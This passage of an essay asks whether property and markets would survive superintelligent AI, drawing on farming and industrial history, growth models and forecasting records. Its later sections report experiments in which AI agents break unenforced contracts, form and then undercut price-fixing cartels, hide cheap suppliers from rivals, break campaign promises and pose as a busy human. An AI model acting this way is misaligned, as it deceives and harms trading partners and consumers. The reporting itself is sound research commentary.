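Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs make, and how much AIs spend without supervision. These figures would help, but they could also rise under continuity, since Alexander's obedient remote workers would make decisions and spend money too. A more informative test would be whether governments still change course when voters do. Suppose voters elect a party that promises to slow the automation of the civil service, and automation continues at the same rate. One case would prove little, because governments broke promises long before AI. But if it happened repeatedly in many countries, it would be strong evidence that elections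 were still held but no longer determined what governments did.

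## What past transformations and past forecasts show

Nobody can yet test these views on a world run by superintelligences. The available evidence comes from two great transformations of economic institutions, the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and from the many past forecasts that can now be checked. All of it is limited because everyone involved had a human mind. Humans eat, grow old and differ only modestly in ability, and every economy so far has needed their work. An institution that lasted because of those facts might not survive if they stop being true, so it matters why an institution lasted as well as whether it did.

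### Property before farming

People began growing crops about 11,500 years ago. In *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, Bowles and Choi (2019) argue that some private property existed before farming and made it possible. Economists have usually explained private property as a response to new technology that made ownership worthwhile.

They begin by doubting that early farming was more productive than foraging. Using data on 15 crops like those the first farmers grew and on five hunter-gatherer populations, they report that an hour of farming produced only 63% as many calories as an hour of foraging. These recent measurements are only indirect evidence about the distant past, but the comparison is biased in farming's favor because the foragers lived mostly on land nobody else wanted. Foragers also understood seeds very well, so lack of knowledge doesn't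 explain why people independently invented farming in perhaps a dozen places at most. Australians never took it up before Europeans arrived, although much of their land suits crops.

Customs of sharing could make farming pointless. About half a century ago, two men of the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, planted some rice. The rest of the group simply harvested it, and the two men, who felt obliged to share it, gave up farming.

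Bowles and Choi model this with an extended version of Maynard Smith's game of hawks and doves. Some people share what they acquire and punish anyone who has refused to share. Others keep what they acquire, fight to defend it, and usually leave other people's possessions alone. Keeping pays better than sharing only if the fraction of the group that already does it is above

(v(1 − m) + c(1 + m)) / 2c

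where v is the value of the goods, c is the cost of losing a fight, and m is the chance that a keeper disputes someone else's possession. Suppose v is 4 and c is 10. If keepers dispute half of all possessions, the threshold is 85% of the group. If they dispute a tenth, it is 73%. Either custom is therefore stable once most people follow it, and a lone would-be owner does badly.

A small group might cross the threshold if enough people departed from custom at once by chance. This is more likely when it is obvious who owns what. The climate became more stable about 11,700 years ago, which let some foragers settle near rich supplies of fish or game. A house or food store has a clearer owner than a wandering herd. Once a group respected such ownership, its members could extend it to fields, which are also easy to mark out and defend. This seems to have happened on the coast of Peru, where fishing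 communities later took up crops. In California, people owned boats, food stores and bead money but did not farm before Europeans came.

The model shows that this sequence could have happened, but evidence of who owned what before writing is scarce. Bowles and Choi also admit that in villages of a hundred families a chance shift would take too long, so people may have agreed on the change. In 2002 they thought technology came first, in 2013 they published simulations in which farming and property developed together, and in 2019 they argued that property came first. Specialists revised the order of events this much even though they knew the outcome, so forecasters should be cautious about inferring future institutions from future technology.

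The first state in southwest Asia appeared about 6,000 years after the first crops there, so farmers apparently owned things for thousands of years without one. This supports the idea that property can rest on mutual restraint, at least among people who can all hurt one another. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* describes how enforcement later shifted from reputation, which works where everyone knows everyone, to punishment by rulers, beginning about 5,000 years ago.

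Some of the consequences took just as long to appear. *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality* (Bowles and Fochesato, 2024) reports that large differences in wealth did not become lasting until at least four thousand years after farming began. An observer a thousand years into the transformation could have seen private property without knowing that it would one day support an aristocracy.

### Landowners and industrialists

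Industrialisation left written records, so it is easier to separate what lasted from what didn't. In Britain, the main functions of economic institutions continued, but their forms and the value of existing claims changed.

| Institution | What it went on doing | How its form changed | What happened to existing claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Settled who could use land and equipment | Fenced private fields replaced much common land, and company shares spread | Many villagers lost customary grazing rights |
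| The firm | Put production under one management | Factories and limited companies replaced much work in the home | Canal shares lost value once railways competed |
| Wage labour | Directed effort and supported households | Fixed factory hours became common | Hand weavers' skills lost most of their market value |
| The taxing state | Enforced rights and raised money | Income tax became permanent after 1842 | Holders of government bonds kept receiving interest |

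Technology did not always come first here either. Bowles and Choi cite the economist Stephen Marglin's work on British factories, some of which replaced work done at home before there was significant new machinery.

Political power helped to determine whose claims survived. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million to compensate slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Poor villagers who lost the use of common land often got little or nothing. Someone could have correctly predicted that "property" would survive industrialisation without foreseeing either outcome.

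The decline of landowners is the most worrying precedent for anyone who hopes to live off capital in an AI economy. When the Industrial Revolution began, they owned most of the capital and controlled Parliament, and industry needed enormous investment. Within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, and in Britain this happened without a revolution. The best returns had moved to factories and railways, often in new firms that outsiders could not easily buy into. Landlords also knew what a field was worth to a farmer but not to a factory owner, so they could not charge enough rent to capture the gains.

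Small losses compound over repeated rounds of growth. If the original owners and their heirs start with all the wealth and keep 99% of their share in each round, they have about half of all wealth after 69 rounds. If they keep only half of their share each time, they have an eighth after three rounds.

British evidence also suggests that landowners' wealth declined in relative terms, but more slowly. The economic historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's very richest men until about 1880, more than a century after industrialisation began. Cheap grain from North America then cut farm rents. How a family fared depended heavily on which land it owned. Landowners with coal under their fields or a growing city nearby did much better, and the Grosvenor family, whose land became Mayfair and Belgravia, is still among the richest in Britain.

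The old landed elite also had things the new industrial elite wanted. Successful industrialists bought country estates and titles and married into landed families. It isn't clear what comparable things the human shareholders of an AI economy could offer.

### Growth in faster and faster modes

Forecasters can also look for a pattern in past growth rates. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a model to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. In the model, the economy grows at a roughly steady rate for a very long time, until a much faster mode of growth takes over.

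| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became the larger part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, which he explained by treating the industrial transition as unfinished. His model combines an old growth mode x and a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). The switch between them is gradual when a is near zero and sudden when a is high. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and workers, and 0.094 for industry, which developed alongside farming.

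Output doubled about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another mode sped up growth by a similar factor, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

That range is less precise than it looks because it comes from two such jumps plus a third between the growth of animal brains and the growth of hunting populations. The hunting figure depends on only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC. When Hanson fitted the same data with a simple sum of four modes, the next doubling time ranged from 18 days to four years. The predicted date of the change also varied with the method, from 1963 to 2162.

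Hanson also tried the models on data that stopped in 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. The version he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it had the industrial mode taking over in 2060 instead of 2020.

Some economists doubt that steady percentage growth is the right pattern to fit. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity, meaning output from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by roughly the same amount each year. If it goes from 100 to 102 in one year, it later goes from 200 to 202, so the growth rate halves. The yearly increase became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that professional forecasts fit this pattern too. These findings concern productivity, while total output also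 grows when there are more workers and machines. If people could copy workers, output might grow explosively even while productivity rose in small steps.

Hanson's paper has almost nothing about institutions, which he took up separately in *The Age of Em*. Growth rates are also a poor guide to when institutions change, since ownership changed thousands of years before growth sped up. In his model, farming came to dominate around 4900 BC, more than four thousand years after the first crops and even longer after the earliest private stores. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* cites evidence that farming populations in the Fertile Crescent for a long time grew no faster than hunter-gatherer populations in western North America.

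Very fast growth would still put pressure on institutions to change form. If output doubled every 2.3 weeks, the economy would grow about 2,500-fold during a six-month lawsuit. Courts, annual taxes and thirty-year mortgages would need to work much faster or stop mattering. Owners would also have less time to adjust, because three doublings of output, which took Britain generations, would take about seven weeks.

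### Marx and Keynes

Karl Marx expected industrial capitalism to hold down wages, concentrate wealth and power, and collapse in a crisis. Goldstein and Salib think he identified real forces but "could not solve for the equilibrium". In their account, property rights and free contracts kept the economy growing, and democratic governments built welfare states that helped people growth would otherwise have left behind. They add that nobody could have foreseen the details, such as ultrasound technician jobs replacing coal mining jobs.

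Marx had some evidence for his forecast. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%. The earlier sixty-year trend had already reversed when Marx published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867, though few people could have been sure of it.

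His prediction may also have made itself less likely to come true. Germany introduced health insurance in 1883 and old-age pensions in 1889 partly because Bismarck wanted to draw workers away from socialism. The major communist revolutions came in Russia and China, which were still mostly agricultural.

Goldstein and Salib treat Marx's failed prediction as a warning to people who predict that AI will concentrate wealth and power. It is a fair warning against assuming that nobody will react. But employers and governments needed workers in the nineteenth century. If machines took over workers' jobs, the kind of reaction that kept Marx's prediction from coming true might be much weaker.

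In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren", John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times as high, and that people might work only fifteen hours a week. Income per person in Britain and the United States is now within his range, but full-time employees there still usually work at least 35 hours.

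Keynes had attached conditions to his growth forecast, including no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War began nine years later, and the world's population has roughly quadrupled. The forecast came true anyway, but his forecast of how that growth would change work did not. He recognized that the desire to be better off than other people might have no limit, but he expected people's other needs to matter less as they grew richer.

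### How well people forecast 25 years ahead

Two famous economists are too small a sample to measure forecasting skill. The best systematic evidence comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some of them specialists, how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. The last 25-year forecast period ended in 2022.

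The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The 25-year averages were:

| Method | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Give every case the average rate of change | 0.10 | 0.17 |
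| Non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The second method is harder to beat than it looks, because it uses the true rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. The nuclear specialists still did far better than it did. Over 25 years, they gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), found that the specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons held regardless of how high a probability had to be to count as predicting an event. On borders, specialists forecast no better than anyone else, although they knew more.

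The researchers chose slow-moving questions that people had a chance of forecasting accurately. Only four specialists took part in 1988, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The results show that people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead, but not that they usually can.

The study's nuclear forecasts are especially relevant to the Singularity. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the non-specialists put it at 13%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. Had one been used before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse with the same forecasts. A good record from a period without a great rupture therefore can't establish who is right about whether one is coming.

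Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found few lessons in past long-range forecasting exercises. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with. Even the people who ran the best-known exercises seem not to have checked their forecasts.

Vague wording was another problem. A 1980 forecast that the world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to compare with the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. But in 1983 someone predicted that large corporate farms with absentee owners would "not account for a significant number of farms" by 2000, and as Muehlhauser points out, nobody can judge that prediction without deciding what counts as large or significant. "Property will survive the Singularity", which is also a forecast about an economic institution, is vague in the same way.

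### Wrong about speed, wrong about institutions

Recent forecasts about AI are easier to check, and many of them were too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

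Todd had made the same mistake. In March 2025 Todd projected existing trends in AI capabilities to the end of 2026, and progress turned out to be faster. Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes been much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for the end-of-2025 result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The actual result was 40.7%. But the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

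Errors like these are fairly easy to learn from because the question has a number and a date, the answer arrives within a year or two, and a forecaster who underestimated the pace of progress can predict faster progress next time. Forecasts about institutions are much harder to correct this way. If someone expects shareholders to keep control of AI companies and a government takes over instead, they were wrong about what would happen, and changing the date would not fix the forecast.

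An error about the speed of change can still lead to an error about ownership. Assadi's case for human property is strongest if AIs spend decades building up savings before they can do without people, so a forecaster who gets the speed wrong by a factor of ten might also be wrong about who owns property. But predicting the speed perfectly would not be enough to predict whether anyone would let AIs own property at all.

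### What the record can calibrate

Recent results justify shortening many AI timelines, and Tetlock's justify some trust in specialists on slow-moving questions, provided nothing overturns the conditions they know. We can't get a probability that markets or property will survive superintelligence from either. Counting past transformations provides only weak evidence. Private property survived both farming and industrialisation, and a standard rule for estimating chances from a few cases (add one to the successes and two to the total) gives it a 3/4 chance of surviving a third transformation. But the same rule gives 1/2 with no cases at all, so the two cases raise the estimate only from 1/2 to 3/4. They may also be the wrong kind of case, because in both of them the owners and the people who might have robbed them were human.

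The reasons behind each outcome are more useful than the count. Bowles and Choi's explanation of property requires agents who can hurt one another and goods whose holder is obvious, and neither condition is unique to humans. If several AIs were evenly matched, this explanation gives some reason to expect property rights to emerge sooner for power stations and data centres, which stay in one place, than for software, which anyone with access can copy. The explanation of why Marx was wrong depends much more on people, because it requires workers whom employers and governments could not replace.

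## What experiments with trading AI agents show

The historical record covers only human traders, but researchers can now run small markets made up entirely of AI agents. Most of these agents are large language models, programs that learn by predicting text, much of it written by people. They can send messages, buy things and run a simulated business. If the patterns economists find among people depend only on scarcity and competing aims, they should appear among these agents too.

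### Choosing the better offer

Hayek's account of prices requires buyers who switch when they find something cheaper. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents do this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 represented businesses such as restaurants. Each customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as parking. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the dishes, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If a customer wanted parking and dishes that usually cost $10, an agent that bought them for $9 at a restaurant with parking gained the customer $11, but one that paid $8 at a restaurant without parking lost the customer $8.

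Agents using GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gains for customers when the researchers gave them the three best matches. With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models did worse, but still better than a buyer who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and never asked about amenities. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

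The agents barely compared offers. They accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and seldom accepted the third. In a market full of such buyers, a business would gain more by replying faster than by cutting its prices. The agents could weigh a price against a customer's needs, but they often stopped before collecting other prices to compare. These were 2025 models, and later ones may compare more offers.

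Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees each told a Claude agent what they wanted to buy or sell and gave it $100 to spend. The agents haggled without human help and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5.

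For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair. So the agents kept trading despite a gap in ability, but the people with the weaker agent got worse prices and mostly didn't notice. Someone bargaining with a superintelligence over their shares would face a much larger gap in ability.

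### Keeping a bargain

Trade over time also needs agents that do what they promised. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol do. In its game, a customer and a supplier negotiate a contract, such as one for catered meals, and then carry it out over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. Nobody enforces the contract, and the researchers told each agent only to do as well for itself as it could.

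The researchers gave the models 180 ready-made contracts to study how agents keep contracts separately from how they write them. They paired each model with a simple program that kept to the contract until the model broke it. Depending on the model and its role, the models broke the contract without provocation in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment once it had all the goods. The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones.

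Economists would expect this of a selfish trader who knows which exchange is the last. It is also the weakness in Salib and Goldstein's plan for peace through many small deals. Breaches fell to between 3% and 13% of games when the researchers changed only the instructions, either telling the agents not to break the contract first or telling them they would deal with the same partner again. The effect of mentioning future dealings is hard to interpret, because the agents may have calculated that a returning partner was worth more than one payment, or they may have recognised the kind of situation in which people usually behave well.

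The agents also negotiated badly when costs and deliveries were very uncertain. In one such setting, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that left both sides better off on average. Unless the researchers suggested it, the agents did not add clauses about what to do if something went wrong.

### Fixing prices

Competing sellers would all earn more if they all charged more, but each can gain by undercutting the others. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, studies this with simulated vending machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a round in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each ran a competing machine for a simulated year and could email one another. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 (Reece, 2026). When the others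 agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose 300 customers each buy a bottle from the cheapest machine and divide evenly when prices are equal. If three sellers keep to an agreed price, each sells 100 bottles at a profit of $0.65 each and earns $65. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent sells all 300 at a profit of $0.64 each and earns $192. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

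In an earlier round, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that charged $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Inc. reported that the model also steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers and kept its own cheap ones secret.

Human cartels often collapse in the same way when nobody can enforce them. But differences between the models also mattered here, because incentives alone can't explain why they behaved differently in the same situation. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less than earlier Claude models had. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Claude Fable 5 then competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 initiated collusion, although all three had the same reasons to collude.

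Prices can also rise without anyone proposing an agreement. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents quickly settled above the competitive price without being told to. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions greatly affected how far above it they settled.

That sensitivity to wording suggests the agents were imitating people, but much simpler programs that aren't trained on human writing also reach high prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) cites experiments with Q-learning, in which a program estimates what each price will earn and updates the estimate after every round.

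*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, cites work suggesting another reason prices can stay high when a few sellers compete repeatedly: their pricing programs stop experimenting too soon. A program that loses money on a low price during an unlucky spell may never try that price again. When researchers force the programs to keep experimenting, prices move back towards the competitive level. If this is the main cause, more capable agents might collude less by accident, though they could still collude deliberately.

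### Lending, voting and punishing

Most of these experiments give the agents a ready-made market, but Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, gave them much less. They ran 24 separate worlds for 25 days each, using GPT and DeepSeek models, with six identical agents per world. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus a little more each time it used its model, and dropped out when its energy reached zero. Without income, an agent that used its model at the average rate would run out in about eight days. Three cybersecurity puzzles a day offered rewards of 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could send messages, vote and give one another energy, but nobody told them to trade, lend or keep promises.

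In a test world without paid work, the agents sent 83 messages but gave one another nothing. In the 12 main worlds with paid work, they made 86 transfers, many of which kept a recipient from dropping out. Across all 24 worlds, the researchers confirmed 20 loans that borrowers repaid within a day. Candidates for leader also offered puzzles for votes. One candidate promised a supporter a puzzle but, after winning, gave the puzzles to three other agents. It later admitted breaking the promise.

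Zhang and Shang also compared leaders who could assign the puzzles with figureheads who could not. Giving leaders this power made the distribution of work and energy more unequal, by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also reduced the number of days on which nobody got any work. The result resembles, on a small scale, North's observation that people with power use the rules to suit themselves, though here the researchers had created the leader's role and its powers.

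None of this required agents to punish one another. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) added punishment to a simulated town of Grok agents, who could steal, hit one another and set fire to buildings. Punishment did not change the behaviour of the agents who received it. In one study, the median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Nearly all of those punishments went to a single agent whose instructions encouraged crime, so this result is weak evidence of how a typical agent would respond.

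Their last study is more relevant to whether enforcement would arise without human help. The researchers divided the agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the town dishonestly. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against its own agents. The victims kept filing complaints, did not retaliate, and never proposed expelling the dishonest organisation's agents, although the rules allowed it. If property depends on owners and bystanders reacting to theft, these agents would have protected it poorly. But they all used one family of models, which the researchers had chosen because it was violent, and the runs were short.

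### What the law would have to supply

In these experiments, the researchers did much of the work of a legal system. In the Microsoft market, for example, software registered every agent and handled every payment. Hadfield and Koh argue that a real economy of AI agents would need institutions to do this work, beginning with a way to identify the agents. Governments had to create legal identities for people, too. China's Qin dynasty, for instance, imposed surnames partly to make people easier to tax.

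One option is to register each agent to a person or company that is liable for everything the agent does. But the law rarely holds people liable for what they could not foresee or control, and someone who tells an agent only to "go make $1 million" may foresee very little of what it will do. Another option is to treat the agent like a corporation, which can sue, be sued and own assets that a court can seize. Salib and Goldstein propose something close to this, though mainly to prevent conflict between humans and AIs.

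Traders also need to know how a potential partner has behaved in the past. A permanent record discourages cheating, but it could also exclude an agent permanently because of one accident. Agents might also erase or falsify their records, and Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which cooperation always breaks down if long-lived participants can do so. Assadi's argument that AIs would respect human property to protect their reputations therefore depends on records that no AI could fake. Governments might also license agents for work in fields such as law and finance, much as they license people.

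Software agents might be able to do without some of these supports, because they could read one another's code. Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each runs a program that cooperates if the other's program is identical and defects otherwise. Neither gains by switching programs, since the other would then defect. They can therefore cooperate without a court, a reputation or any future dealings. This is one reason Hadfield and Koh reject the idea that economists can simply relabel the humans in their existing models as AIs.

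### Imitation or necessity

Language models are trained on economics textbooks, contracts and news stories about cartels, so an agent that offers a loan may be repeating what people do in similar stories. In Project Deal, one Claude agent wrote that it had replied late because it was busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a human online.

The agents were also not superintelligent, and they were often copies of one model with different instructions, which raises Kulveit's question of how to count them. If 69 copies all haggle the same way, they may be closer to one observation than to 69. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) adds that economic experiments with language models often involve only two agents and a fixed way of interacting.

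Zhang and Shang came closest to separating imitation from necessity, because they changed the wording and the real stakes independently. They removed the instruction to survive in four worlds, replaced political terms with neutral symbols in another four, and removed the effects of running out of energy in four more. Agents made 41 transfers in the four ordinary worlds used for comparison, 46 or 47 in each group with changed wording, and 1 in the group without stakes.

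The agents therefore seem to have responded to consequences more than to words. But the evidence is limited, because at least 39 of the 41 transfers came from two worlds, both using GPT. Loans fell from 12 to 1 after either change of wording, and all 12 had come from those two worlds. Lending may have depended partly on how the researchers described the situation, or the difference may be chance.

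A better test would compare language models with agents that had never learned from human text, but started by acting at random and learned only by trial and error. Both kinds could play the contest over nesting sites from Maynard Smith's theory of ownership, in which respect for whoever came first is stable only if a player loses more from an injury than the prize is worth. Researchers would set the loss from an injury at 10 points and the prize at 4 points in some populations and 12 in others. They would also have to disguise the game, since a language model that recognised it could recall the answer.

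| What the researchers find | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of agent respect possession when the prize is 4 and fight when it is 12 | The situation produces the rule |
| Only the language models respect possession, and they do so at both prizes | The language models are imitating people |
| Both kinds follow some rule when the prize is 4, but only the language models consistently favour whoever came first | The situation produces a need for a rule, and human text determines which one |

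The last result is possible because the opposite rule, under which owners always give way to newcomers, is equally stable. The researchers would need many separate populations to detect this result, since each would settle on a rule only once. They would also need several learning methods, because agents that explore too little might not find any rule, just as simple pricing programs may not find the competitive price.

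Even a clear result would apply only to agents about as capable as those tested. Researchers could repeat the experiment with each new generation of models. If respect for possession still depended on the prize as the agents became more capable, that would be some reason to expect the same of minds beyond human ability. If that dependence faded, the earlier agents had probably been copying people.
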